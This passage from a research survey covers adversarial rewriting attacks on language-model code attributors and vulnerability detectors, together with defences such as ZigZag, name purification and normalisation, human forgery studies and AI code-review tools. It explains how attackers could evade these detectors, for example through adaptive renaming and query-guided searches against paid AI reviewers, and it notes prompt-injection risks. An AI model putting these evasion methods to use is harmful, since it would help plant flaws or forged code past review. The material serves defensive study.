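| UniXcoder | 223 million | 68% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 74% | 28.7% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 69% | 56.6% |

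All the language models except Code Llama were harder to fool than PbNN. Code Llama may have done badly because the researchers had too little memory to train all of it and adjusted only 0.24% of its parameters. Among the other language models, the larger and more accurate ones were easier to fool. This held even on the programs that all of them had attributed correctly, where the attack success rate was 13.4% for CodeBERT and 19.2% for DeepSeek-Coder.

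These figures measure average-case robustness, because each attack applied one preset rewrite rather than the most effective one for each program. Each program had about nine valid rewrites. If each rewrite had independently fooled ContraBERT_C 15.7% of the time, at least one would have worked on about 77% of the programs. The true figure is probably lower, because several rewrites probably fool the model on the same programs, but it must still be well above the average rate if different rewrites work on different programs.

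Dipongkor and colleagues also tested ALERT, a guided attack that uses the model's confidence to choose new variable names, and found the models much less robust than they had appeared. ALERT succeeded 67% to 80% of the time against the five smaller language models, while renaming by GPT-4o succeeded 18% to 25% of the time. The researchers consider ALERT unrealistic because it needs the public model from which the attributor was trained, and a company would keep its own system behind a query service. But anybody can download CodeBERT and related models, and the SCAD attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded more than 60% of the time in untargeted tests against older attributors that revealed only an author's name.

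#### Contrastive pre-training

The two ContraBERT models are versions of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with additional *contrastive* pre-training, which teaches a model to represent a program and its rewritten version by similar numbers. In essence, it reduces

L = −log( e^(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ over j of e^(s(z, z_j)/τ) ),

where z represents a program, z⁺ its rewritten version and z_j each candidate for comparison, including z⁺. The function s measures similarity and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the rewritten version is much closer to the original than any other program is. The rewrites include renaming variables and functions, reordering statements and adding dead code, so the model has to rely more on structure than on names.

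The overall benefit was small. Attack success was 2.1 percentage points lower for ContraBERT_C than for CodeBERT, and 1.3 points lower for ContraBERT_G than for GraphCodeBERT. Dipongkor and colleagues found a larger benefit for renaming and reordering, which are among the rewrites used in the pre-training. This is further evidence that models become more resistant to the rewrites used in their training. Accuracy did not consistently fall. ContraBERT_C was more accurate than CodeBERT on LeetCode but less accurate on contest C++ code (94% compared with 98%).

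#### Reliance on many kinds of token

Dipongkor and colleagues also looked at which parts of a program influenced each model. They used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each token (a word or symbol of code) contributes to an answer, and averaged the results over 14 categories such as comments, operators and literals. The four smallest models relied on many categories. PbNN relied mainly on comments and preprocessor lines, UniXcoder on names, and Code Llama on keywords.

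A model that uses many kinds of clue can still identify the author when a rewrite removes one of them. Removing the comments deprives PbNN of one of its two main clues, while CodeBERT can still use statements and operators. But the typical rewrite in this experiment affected 11 of the 14 categories, which leaves few clues untouched. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clues. Combining several rewrites would test the explanation better, because a model with varied clues should then lose much of its advantage.

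### Asking a language model who wrote it

General-purpose language models can compare coding styles without special training. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, gave models pairs of C++ programs and asked whether the same person had written both. The best two, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered correctly up to about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

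The researchers ran a tournament to choose among many authors. With 500 candidates and one sample by each, the model compared the unknown program with up to 12 samples at a time and picked the most similar. Successive rounds left 42 candidates, then four, then one. GPT-4o named the right author for 66% of 300 GitHub programs, at about $1.58 per program. It did much worse when it could reject every candidate. In a Java test with three to ten candidates, it made the more serious kind of error, wrongly naming a listed author, for 82% to 91% of the programs whose real author was not on the list.

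Choi and colleagues then tested the pairwise comparison on rewritten code. In half the pairs, both programs had the same author, who had disguised one of them. In the other half, the programs had different authors, one of whom had rewritten a program to imitate the other's. In one version of the prompt, the researchers warned the model that some samples might contain such changes. The table shows GPT-4o's results with the most detailed prompt.

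| Code | Same-author pairs recognised | Different-author pairs recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 85% |
| Tree-search rewrites | 56 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 65.5% |
| Tree-search rewrites, with warning | 59 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 70% |

The 70% is the best result for any model and prompt on the tree-search rewrites. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the same prompt and warning, reached 59% and recognised only 27 of the 100 same-author pairs. The gain with the warning was nine more correct answers out of 200, which could be due to chance. On rewrites made with RoPGen's style attack, GPT-4o reached at most 59% without the warning.

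Choi and colleagues do not describe searching for rewrites that fool GPT-4o or Gemini. They tested whether rewrites from methods designed for older attribution models would also work on these models. The rewrites hid many shared authors, although the imitations fooled GPT-4o hardly more often than ordinary code by two different people. A search guided by GPT-4o's answers would probably find more effective disguises. Cost might discourage some attackers, since 1,000 tournaments would cost about $1,580 at the reported price, but comparing single pairs is much cheaper.

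Choi and colleagues contrast GPT-4o's 34.5% error rate with the 77% to 81% impersonation rates against the older systems. These measures are too different to compare, because the older attack had to make a model choose one particular author out of 204, while here the model only had to answer yes or no. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

### Hardening a detector with two classifiers

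Li and colleagues proposed ZigZag, a method for training vulnerability detectors, in 2021. They argue that rewritten programs often end up close to a classifier's decision boundary, where a small change can reverse the answer. ZigZag therefore trains two classifiers with different boundaries on the same features, which are the numbers that an earlier part of the network computes from the code.

Write c₁(x) and c₂(x) for the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to program x being vulnerable. Training first teaches both of them to classify the original programs, then alternates between two phases:

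1. **Push the classifiers apart.** The features stay fixed. The classifiers must still be right about the original programs, but they must disagree as much as possible about rewritten programs that at least one of them gets wrong. This phase minimises the error on the originals minus the average of |c₁(x) − c₂(x)| on those difficult programs.
2. **Bring their answers together.** The classifiers stay fixed. The features change to minimise the average of |c₁(x) − c₂(x)| over all the rewritten programs.

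For example, if the classifiers give a rewritten program probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the second phase looks for features that bring those numbers closer together. Repeating the phases should produce features that depend less on how somebody wrote the code. However, both classifiers could still agree on the wrong label.

Li and colleagues tested four detectors on original programs and on versions made with eight rewrites from Tigress. The defender used three of these rewrites in training. The table shows percentages before and after hardening.

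| Detector | Flaws missed | False alarms | F1 on unmodified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices, recurrent network | 68.1 → 19.2 | 19.9 → 8.4 | 88.1 → 92.0 |
| Functions, convolutional network | 49.9 → 29.5 | 41.6 → 21.4 | 82.1 → 83.1 |
| Functions, recurrent network | 46.3 → 22.7 | 38.7 → 17.8 | 88.2 → 85.5 |
| Functions, syntax-tree paths | 45.9 → 21.1 | 37.7 → 16.8 | 88.0 → 86.6 |

The improvement is large, and performance on ordinary code falls only slightly. But for the slice detector, most of the gain came from conventional adversarial training, which had already cut the share of missed flaws from 68.1% to about 32%. The two-classifier method also increased training time from 4.7 to 11.5 hours.

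The hardened slice detector missed 18% of flaws on average after the three rewrites it was trained on and 21% after the other five. This seems to conflict with Risse and Böhme's finding that training on one rewrite doesn't help with another. The reason may be that all eight rewrites came from the same tool, Tigress. In the paper's example, Tigress's rule for splitting a function also turned a for loop into a while loop, replaced arrays with pointers and filled in the values of macros. If its other rules make similar side changes, training on three of them would partly prepare a detector for the rest. Testing the detector on rewrites from a different tool would show whether the benefit extends beyond Tigress.

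The results on real software are less reassuring. Li and colleagues took known flaws in FFmpeg, Wireshark and OpenSSL that at least one rewrite could hide from a detector. The hardened slice detector found each of its 19 flaws after at least one of the eight rewrites, but an attacker could still hide 12 of them by choosing a different one. For the three hardened function-level detectors, an attacker could still hide 6 of 8, 9 of 10 and 11 of 12 flaws. Hardening reduced the number of rewrites that worked on each flaw, but usually not to zero.

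The experiments did not combine these rewrites or use a search to choose them, so an attacker who adapts to the hardened detector might fool it more often. Li and colleagues also leave open whether ZigZag works against small edits, because Tigress changes much of the code.

### Repairing suspicious names

A defender can also clean the code first and leave the detector unchanged. In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used language models to find and replace names that an attacker might have chosen. A judge model scores a program's names from 1 to 5 for how well they describe their purpose and whether an experienced programmer might have picked them. A purifier model then replaces the unnatural ones. The researchers trained both models from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using scores and repairs by GPT-4.

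The idea relies on renaming attacks producing names that look unnatural. GPT-4 gave a score of 1 or 2 for naturalness to 96% of the successful examples that ALERT produced against a CodeBERT vulnerability detector, even though ALERT tries to choose natural names. Human programmers gave similar scores.

The table shows how often each defence restored the right answer after a successful renaming attack on a vulnerability detector.

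| Detector | Adversarial training | Purification | Adversarial training, unfamiliar attack | Purification, unfamiliar attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 92.2% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| CodeGPT | 88.5% | 93.4% | 66.0% | 97.3% |
| PLBART | 87.5% | 87.2% | 82.4% | 87.3% |

On the four familiar attacks, purification did only slightly better than adversarial training, and for PLBART it did slightly worse. Its main advantage was against a fifth attack that neither defence had used in training. Purification may generalise better because the purifier looks for bad names of any kind rather than names from a particular attack. But it offers no obvious protection against dead code or changed loops.

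If the judge treats scores of 1 or 2 as signs of an attack, it wrongly flags 3.9% of clean code from the vulnerability dataset. Among 10,000 programs, ten of them attacked, it would flag about 390 clean ones and at most ten attacked ones, which would make it a poor alarm for a human team. A false flag matters less if it only leads to names in the program being replaced, but Mu and colleagues don't report how purifying clean programs affects the detector's accuracy. The detectors were already about 99% accurate on this test collection, which suggests that the collection was easier than most real software.

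Mu and colleagues made their adversarial examples against unprotected models and purified them afterwards. An attacker who knew about the defence could run each candidate through the purifier before querying the detector, and keep names that survive or whose replacements still mislead the detector. The paper also suggests using the naturalness score as a constraint on renaming attacks, which would directly help an attacker get names past the judge. Research on image classifiers suggests that the defence would protect less against such attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that attacks tailored to a purification defence would probably make it less effective, and that earlier work on one such defence had not tried them.

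### Why normalising code helps only one of the tasks

Purification is a limited form of normalisation, which rewrites all programs into a standard style. It can make a detector more robust, but it takes away what an attributor needs. Suppose that one programmer writes:

```c
if (len > 64)
    return;
memcpy(buf, src, len);
```

and another writes:

```c
if (64 < n) { return; }
memcpy(dst, input, n);
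```

A normaliser could turn both into:

```c
if (v1 > 64) { return; }
memcpy(v2, v3, v1);
```

A vulnerability detector can still identify that the program checks the length before copying, but an attributor can no longer tell the two programmers apart because it has lost the names, the braces and the order of the comparison.

Let c(x) be the normalised form of program x, and let T be a rewrite that the normaliser fully reverses, so that c(T(x)) = c(x). Then for any model M,

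M(c(T(x))) = M(c(x)).

The attacker can't change the model's answer by applying T, no matter how long they search. This is a stronger guarantee than adversarial training can give, and it doesn't require retraining on every new attack. For an attributor, the same equation means that the model always gives the same answer for two authors whose programs differ only by T, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

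Existing results fit this argument. Horlboge and colleagues' 13 normalisation rules for C, which need no access to an attribution model, removed most of the Abuhamad system's accuracy. Mu and colleagues also tested their purifier on authorship attribution. The table shows how often it restored CodeBERT's correct answer in each task after three renaming attacks.

| Attack | Vulnerability detection | Authorship attribution |
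|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 97.3% | 76.9% |
| MHM | 95.1% | 70.8% |
| RNNS | 99.5% | 69.0% |

Part of the gap probably arises because the purifier was not trained on attribution. But even if a purifier generates sensible names, they may not be the ones a particular author would have used, so more training might not close the gap.

Normalisation has limits for detectors too. Since no algorithm can recognise all equivalent programs, a normaliser can undo only the rewrites that its rules cover. Zhu and colleagues point out that an attacker can apply several rewrites in different orders, which makes them harder to reverse. A normaliser could also accidentally repair the flaw or remove information that a detector needs.

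Giving a detector more information about a program's structure doesn't stop style from affecting its answers either. *LLMxCPG* (2025) describes a detector that uses a graph of the program to guide a language model. On the PrimeVul dataset, fixed rewrites raised its recall but lowered its precision, so it missed fewer flaws but a larger share of its alarms were false. Counting only missed flaws would have made this change look like an improvement.

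An attributor has to rely on some elements of style, with no guarantee that attackers can't change them. RoPGen's training pushes a model toward elements that are harder to change, because a program keeps its original author's label even after its 23 attributes are changed to match another author's. PbNN's loss of 17 percentage points on contest C++ code suggests that identifying authors had depended heavily on those easily changed attributes.

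## Studies with programmers and real repositories

Programmers can also imitate one another's style by hand, without a search algorithm, and other programmers can try to spot the imitations. Both kinds of experiment have mostly used contest code. Studies of real repositories examine messier code and, in one case, actual forgeries.

### Forgery by hand

In *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style* (2018), Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno asked 28 C and C++ programmers, including 16 professionals and 10 students, to imitate somebody else's code. The participants tried to fool the Caliskan system, trained on Code Jam programs by 5, 20 or 50 authors. They imitated the five authors with the most files, about 43 each, so the system had plenty of material for learning those authors' styles. When those five were the only candidates, it made no errors on ordinary code.

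Each participant studied programs by two authors, then rewrote a program by one of them to look like the other's work. Participants didn't know which features the attribution system used. After a first attempt, they could test the forgery against the system and keep editing. The researchers discarded two forgeries that no longer did the same job as the original, leaving 27.

| Result, averaged over the three lists | First attempt | After testing |
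|---|---|---|
| System names the imitated author | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| System fails to name the original author | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The first-attempt result better indicates how an attacker who can't query the model would do. With so few forgeries, the true rate behind the 70% could be from about 52% to 83%. (The published percentages fit 30 attempts rather than 27.) Final success was 66.6% with five authors and 73.3% with 50. From this difference of only two forgeries, Simko and colleagues conclude that a shorter list of authors makes the system more robust.

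Most of the edits were simple. Twenty-five participants renamed variables, 23 copied whole lines from the imitated author's programs, 22 changed the included libraries and 19 moved variable declarations. Ten added or removed functions, but only one substantially reworked a function's logic. The simple edits worked because an average of 55% of the system's features involved a name, a library call, a macro or a literal value. In a typical forgery, fewer than a quarter of the features kept their original values.

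The tree search later reached 77% with 204 candidate authors, so its main advantage over a patient human may be saving labour. *Style Counsel* (McKnight and Goldberg, 2018) automated only part of the work, with a tool that uses the decision rules inside a random forest to recommend edits to programmers who want to hide their own style or imitate someone else's.

### Whether readers notice

Simko and colleagues then gave 12 programs to 21 other programmers, mostly students. Four were by one author, four were forgeries of that author's style and four were by other people. The programmers first said whether the author had written each program. The researchers then warned them that some programs might be forgeries and had them judge the same 12 again. Finally, each programmer saw pairs of programs that solved the same problem, one genuine and one forged, and had to pick the forgery.

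| Task | Forgeries that fooled the readers | Correct answers on unforged programs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 56.6% | 92.7% |
| After the warning | 23.7% | 76.2% |
| Picking the forgery from a pair | 53.1% | – |

Simko and colleagues take the drop from 56.6% to 23.7% as a sign that people can learn to detect forgeries without seeing examples. But accuracy over all 12 programs did not change:

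before: (8 × 0.927 + 4 × 0.434) / 12 ≈ 76%

after: (8 × 0.762 + 4 × 0.763) / 12 ≈ 76%.

The readers may have become more suspicious of everything. General suspicion doesn't help with the pairs, where exactly one program is a forgery, and the readers did no better than chance on them. But some of their new mistakes were harmless. If a reader called another author's genuine program a forgery, the scoring counted an error even though the reader had correctly ruled out the author in question.

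Forgeries are probably much rarer in practice than one program in three. If ten of 1,000 programs were forged, the same warning would help catch about three more forgeries and cause about 163 more errors on genuine code.

The most useful clues concerned how a programmer used a feature, not whether it was there. One reader noticed that a forgery included the assertion library but contained no assertions. The same reader saw underscores used as variable names in a long loop, whereas the real author used them only in very short functions. Small irregularities were less reliable, and another reader suspected a genuine program because one loop lacked the usual braces. Spacing helped some readers, but partly because the researchers had standardised the layout of the sample programs and not that of the forgeries.

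Quiring and colleagues tested whether readers could spot programs rewritten by their automatic attack. Their 15 participants were four undergraduates, six graduate students and five professionals. Each received nine solutions to the same contest problem, written by nine different authors. Three were unmodified examples. Participants had to sort the other six into originals and rewrites, knowing that three were rewrites. On average, they classified 60% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The professionals scored 60%, the graduate students 56% and the undergraduates 67%.

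A reader who knows there are three rewrites and marks three files can get only zero, two, four or six answers right, so individual scores vary a lot. Fifteen people who guessed would average 60% or more about 6% of the time. The 95% interval for the true average runs from about 47% to 73%. The test therefore rules out rewrites that nearly everyone would spot, but it can't distinguish undetectable rewrites from ones readers identify 70% of the time. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of the average would take nearly 80 participants.

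The study also measured only whether the code looked natural, not how well it imitated the author, because participants had no samples of that author's code. Maintainers might notice more if they have reviewed a colleague's code for years, or less if they don't expect a forgery. Several participants were wrongly suspicious of unused type abbreviations and inconsistent operators in unmodified files, which suggests that ordinary contest code is untidy enough to hide some rewrites.

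### Imitating developers on GitHub

In *Adversarial Authorship Attribution in Open-Source Projects* (2019), Matyukhina, Stakhanova and colleagues compared contest code with code from real projects. They collected 558 Java files by 62 GitHub developers and 558 contest files by 62 other authors. The GitHub files averaged 303 lines, and the contest files averaged 74.

Their attacker downloads the target's public code and looks for transformations that make their own code resemble it. For each transformation M, the attack computes

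θ(M) = Σ over s and t of cos(φ(s), φ(M(t))),

where s runs over the target's files, t over the attacker's files, and φ turns a file into its features. The cosine is 1 when two files have the same features in the same proportions. The attack keeps the best transformation of each kind, such as one for brackets and one for names, and can reuse them on any file. It never queries the attribution model, but the attacker has to know which features the model uses.

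The table gives results for four feature sets, all with a random forest classifier. An imitator counted as successful only if the model attributed all of their test files to the target, so the success rate per file is at least as high as the rate per imitator.

| Features | Accuracy, contest | Accuracy, GitHub | Imitation, contest | Imitation, GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan | 97.3% | 80.9% | 73.5% | 68.1% |
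| Ding, 56 style measures | 73.8% | 67.3% | 53.4% | 40.9% |
| Kothari, layout and short character strings | 86.6% | 80.2% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Burrows, runs of six tokens | 73.3% | 69.6% | 100% | 100% |

Real code made attribution less accurate with all four feature sets but did little to prevent imitation. On GitHub, a match from the Caliskan features would be at most about 1.2 times as likely if the named developer wrote the code as if an imitator did (0.809 / 0.681). The Ding features were the hardest to imitate because the transformations could change only 32 of the 56. They were also the least accurate on GitHub, where a related attack meant only to hide the author cut their accuracy to zero.

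The experiment tested only the models, and the imitation may work less well on people. One transformation replaces all the names in the attacker's code with names from the target's code, and those names may make no sense in a different program.

Every imitator was also one of the 62 developers on the list, so the results include no error rate for code by someone outside it. When somebody plants code in an open project, the culprit might well be such an outsider. The experiments with forgers by Simko and colleagues and by Quiring and colleagues also lack this error rate.

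### Detecting a hijacked account

Ravich and Fire also used their verification model to check whether a commit fits the submitting account's earlier work. The model turns the code change and its message into numbers, and a detector measures the cosine distance between each new commit and the account's previous commits, usually the last 20. The assumed attacker can be anyone who has stolen an account and makes no effort to write like its owner.

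In the first test, the researchers put the wrong author's name on 10% of Linux kernel commits. With a threshold that raised a false alarm on 1% of genuine commits, the detector caught 62.7% of the mislabelled ones from the code alone and 77.2% from the commit message alone. Real impersonation is much rarer. If one commit in 10,000 were forged, the message-based detector would raise about 130 false alarms for every forgery it caught.

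A ranked list suits such rare events better, because reviewers can start with the most unusual commits. The table shows how many genuine commits ranked above the forged ones. The rankings in the last column are based on the commit message for small changes and on the code for large ones.

| Test | Message only | Code only | Chosen by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mislabelled kernel commits, about 60,000 in the queue, median | 81 | 886 | 50 |
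| PHP, 26,680 in the queue, before both forgeries | 605 | 13,622 | 274 |
| ForceMemo, separate queue for each repository, median | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The PHP test used two backdoor commits that intruders submitted under maintainers' names in 2021. ForceMemo was a 2026 campaign in which attackers used stolen accounts to replace commits in Python repositories. These results are encouraging because the researchers did not retrain the model on either case. But two PHP forgeries are too few to establish a detection rate, and the ForceMemo median leaves out 34 of the 62 malicious commits in the collection, which had no score, mostly because the accounts had too little history. In four of the 28 repositories with a score, a reviewer would have had to read 31% to 42% of the queue to reach the forgery.

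An intruder who knew about the detector could probably do better. Both PHP forgeries were small, so their high ranking depended mainly on their commit messages, which are easier to imitate than code. The intruder could also control which signal the detector uses by choosing the size of a change. Ravich and Fire acknowledge both weaknesses. The mislabelled kernel commits may also have been easy to spot because of their subject matter. A networking developer's change would look odd under a file-system developer's name, whatever its style.

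### Shared styles and shared files

Colleagues on a real project often share conventions, which makes their code harder to tell apart than that of contest entrants, who write alone and follow no house style. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, measured 27 features of naming style in public GitHub repositories. In five of six programming languages, naming styles were more similar between repositories whose owners were closer in the network of collaborators. A model may therefore misattribute code mostly to the true author's colleagues, who are also likely suspects. If so, the earlier estimate of 1,900 to 1 would be much too high for two people on the same team.

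Automatic formatting leaves much of the evidence of authorship in place. Matyukhina and colleagues reformatted their files in three standard styles, and most of the feature sets still identified more than 70% of the programmers. About 80% of the programmers already followed Java's official conventions, so the formatting had little to change. By contrast, a rare bracket style cut the accuracy of the Ding features on contest code from 73.8% to 11.3%.

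There is a bigger gap in the evidence on files written by several people. Matyukhina and colleagues excluded any repository whose history contained more than one name and email address, and *RoPGen* describes attribution with multiple authors as "little understood". If one person wrote a function and another later fixed two lines, attributing the whole file to either of them is partly wrong. An attacker could also hide a small change among other people's code. Ravich and Fire deal with this by judging each commit separately, but the code in a small commit contains few clues.

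The recorded author may also be wrong. Researchers usually take names from the commit history. Ravich and Fire cite a survey of 50,328 critical open-source projects in which only 2% of users cryptographically signed all their commits. Even a valid signature shows only that someone had the key, not who wrote the code.

### Code written by AI assistants

Programmers can submit AI-written code under their own names, so its style may not be theirs. Coding agents are already common. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 GitHub repositories had adopted them by February 2026. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much!*, found adoption more than twice as high in new projects as in their earlier sample. In the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) followed, the share of non-bot commits attributed to AI rose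 from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. These counts miss some AI-written code because agents don't always sign their commits. *Agent or Human?* (2026) is about detecting the unsigned ones.

AI assistance changes some of the features that attribution relies on. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports more comments and smaller, more localised commits. Tamura and Tsugawa found longer names in repositories with signs of AI use. They also found less variety of naming style among recently created repositories, with marked declines around 2023 and 2024 in several languages. Human habits may also be changing. According to *code_transformed* (2025), single-letter variable names, which most language models avoid, have become less common on GitHub. The timing is consistent with AI influencing how people write code but doesn't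 prove it, and undetected AI-written code could produce the same trend.

Language models have recognisable coding styles. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites a classifier that was more than 95% accurate at identifying which of five models had written a program. If two developers use the same model, an attribution system may identify the model but reveal little about either developer. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) separates three tasks: identifying the model, identifying a human author, and detecting joint work by a human and a model.

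An invented example shows how much this could matter. On the GitHub data, a match from the Caliskan features favours developer B over an unrelated developer on the list by about 260 to 1, if errors spread evenly. Suppose that an assistant writes 20% of everyone's files in its own style, and that the system names B for 10% of those files because B's training samples contain similar code. The ratio falls to

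(0.8 × 0.809 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.0031 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 30.

Nobody here is trying to deceive the system. The loss comes from the chance that B and the other developer used the same assistant.

A detector of hijacked accounts might flag a maintainer as an intruder when they start using an AI assistant, and might miss an intruder who uses the maintainer's usual assistant. Ravich and Fire did not identify or remove AI-written commits, so their results don't show how often either error would happen. There seems to be no published measurement of how much less accurately human authors can be identified when real repositories contain AI-written code.

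There is little evidence on deliberate imitation by current models either. The rewriting experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest. Pordanesh and Tan, for example, had those models translate Java into C++ and back to force new style choices.

In a newer test, described in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write product reviews in the style of particular people. Most struggled, though Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best. Gupta and Ishihara caution that copying an author's text can look like imitating their style. The same caution applies to code, since most of the human forgers had copied whole lines. Models that write code might do better or worse than these results suggest, because code leaves less freedom than prose but can be tested automatically.

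## How the tools are used and what incidents show

The harm from a missed flaw depends on whether a person still reads the change closely after the tool gives its answer. That reader may catch the flaw, but probably nobody will if the tool's approval is enough to merge the change.

### What the tools decide

Most AI reviewers only advise on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents examine the change and the surrounding code for problems. The service checks each suspected problem against how the code behaves and posts those that pass as comments. Its status check always ends as "neutral", so it never blocks a merge. Teams can write their own rule to block merges based on the number of serious findings.

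GitHub's reviewer, Copilot, used to work the same way. In older documentation, GitHub stated that Copilot always left a comment and never approved a pull request. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a change on 1 September that lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the number a project requires, and limit this to certain files. The option is off by default, and any new commit cancels the approval.

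According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, Codex Security uses a model to scan merged commits and the project's history, then tests likely flaws by trying to reproduce them in an isolated container. Because it scans code after the merge, it serves as a second check and can't stop flawed code from being merged.

| Tool | If it finds a flaw | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Code Review | Comments, and a team's own rule may block the merge | The change goes ahead to any other checks |
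| Copilot, default setting | Comments | The change goes ahead to any other checks |
| Copilot, approvals turned on | Comments | May approve, which counts as a reviewer's vote |
| Codex Security | Tries to reproduce the flaw and may propose a patch | No report |

The last column matters most for evasion. If a tool misses a well-hidden flaw, blocking merges on its findings gives no more protection than only posting comments, because there is no finding to act on.

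Letting Copilot approve changes adds a new risk that, in a project requiring one approval, a change might merge without any other person approving it. Someone with merge permission still has to merge it, which limits what an outsider can do, but an insider or an intruder with a stolen maintainer's account may already have that permission.

A failed review can also look like a clean one. When Anthropic's service crashes or times out, its check ends as "neutral", as it does after a clean review, and only the title and details differ. A team that automates its merges would need to read those details to tell the two apart.

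GitHub offers a gate that blocks a merge until the author has dealt with code-quality findings. The gate seems to rely on CodeQL, a rule-based analysis engine, since GitHub describes the quality checks on pull requests as CodeQL queries that don't use a language model. The attacks on learned detectors therefore don't apply to it directly, although a rule-based engine also misses some problems.

An attacker could afford to test rewrites on Anthropic's service. A review costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes, so HogVul's average of 69 queries would cost about $1,000 to $1,700 and take 23 hours if the reviews ran one after another. However, the review comments don't include the scores that HogVul uses to guide its search.

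### What the makers say about hostile code

The clearest warnings concern *prompt injection*, in which text in the material under review gives the model instructions. Microsoft (2026) points out that AI reviewers read titles, descriptions and comments that outsiders control, and that the surrounding software then acts on the model's output. In the instructions for its GitHub security-review tool, Anthropic warns that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that teams should use it only on trusted pull requests.

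This restriction excludes the changes that most need checking, because a planted flaw is more likely to come from someone the maintainers have no reason to trust. Anthropic still promotes the tool as a way to analyse every new pull request automatically, though it recommends that a maintainer approve each outside contributor's change before the tool runs. A maintainer may notice an odd instruction in a comment, but is less likely to notice an ordinary-looking rewrite that makes a flaw harder to find.

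The makers say much less about such rewrites. GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and may be biased towards certain coding styles, so it tells users to add careful human review. The bias warning comes closest to the search attacks, but GitHub presents it as a quality problem, not as something an attacker could exploit. OpenAI likewise says that Codex Security does not replace manual review, and recommends using it alongside rule-based scanners. Its FAQ explains how reproducing a flaw removes false alarms, but gives no figure for missed flaws and doesn't discuss code written to evade detection.

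Teams can also steer several of these reviewers with instruction files kept in the project. This helps a reviewer follow local rules, but the files then need as much protection as the code.

### Flaws found in 2026

Despite their makers' warnings, the tools have found many flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical.

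Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models find in open-source projects. The May figures below come from a mailing-list post archived by Openwall (2026) and from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
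| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Share confirmed, among those that outside firms reviewed | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This rate may not hold for the other 31,590, since Anthropic prioritizes severe flaws and the reviewed candidates are probably not a random sample. The confirmed bugs also include some that had already been reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

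VulnCheck's review is much less favourable, counting only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed. It also tracked 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, that credit Anthropic. These make up about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. Neither company explains the gap between 217 and 629. One possible reason is that the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only once its details are public.

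One of VulnCheck's criticisms seems to rest on a misunderstanding of what the ledger counts as a duplicate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise in duplicates from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months shows that the models had reported many bugs more than once. VulnCheck takes the rise as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) also concludes that VulnCheck misread some of the figures, and adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own software.

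VulnCheck has a stronger case on the quality of unreviewed reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced free scans for projects that ask for them, because human review could not keep up. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from this service did not describe vulnerabilities. They had confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on the other nine. Experts have already searched curl's code thoroughly, so other projects may see better results. Claude also gave higher severity ratings than maintainers did. Among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

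Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that an outside firm reviewed before Anthropic reported them, but only 5% of those Anthropic sent directly. Maintainers had fixed the flaws in 94% of the 87 reports from Google's Big Sleep, a smaller programme that sends selected reports. The programmes differ in targets, severity and age, so review alone may not explain the gap.

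Across all software, new CVE records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Records crediting an AI system with the discovery rose from 268 to 2,290. Most records don't list a tool, so AI was probably involved in many more. AI tools now find thousands of real flaws, including some that people had missed for years.

### Why this record can't measure evasion

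All these records count flaws that somebody found. Let F be the number of real flaws that a tool reports, A the number of false alarms and M the number of flaws it misses. Then

precision = F / (F + A) and recall = F / (F + M).

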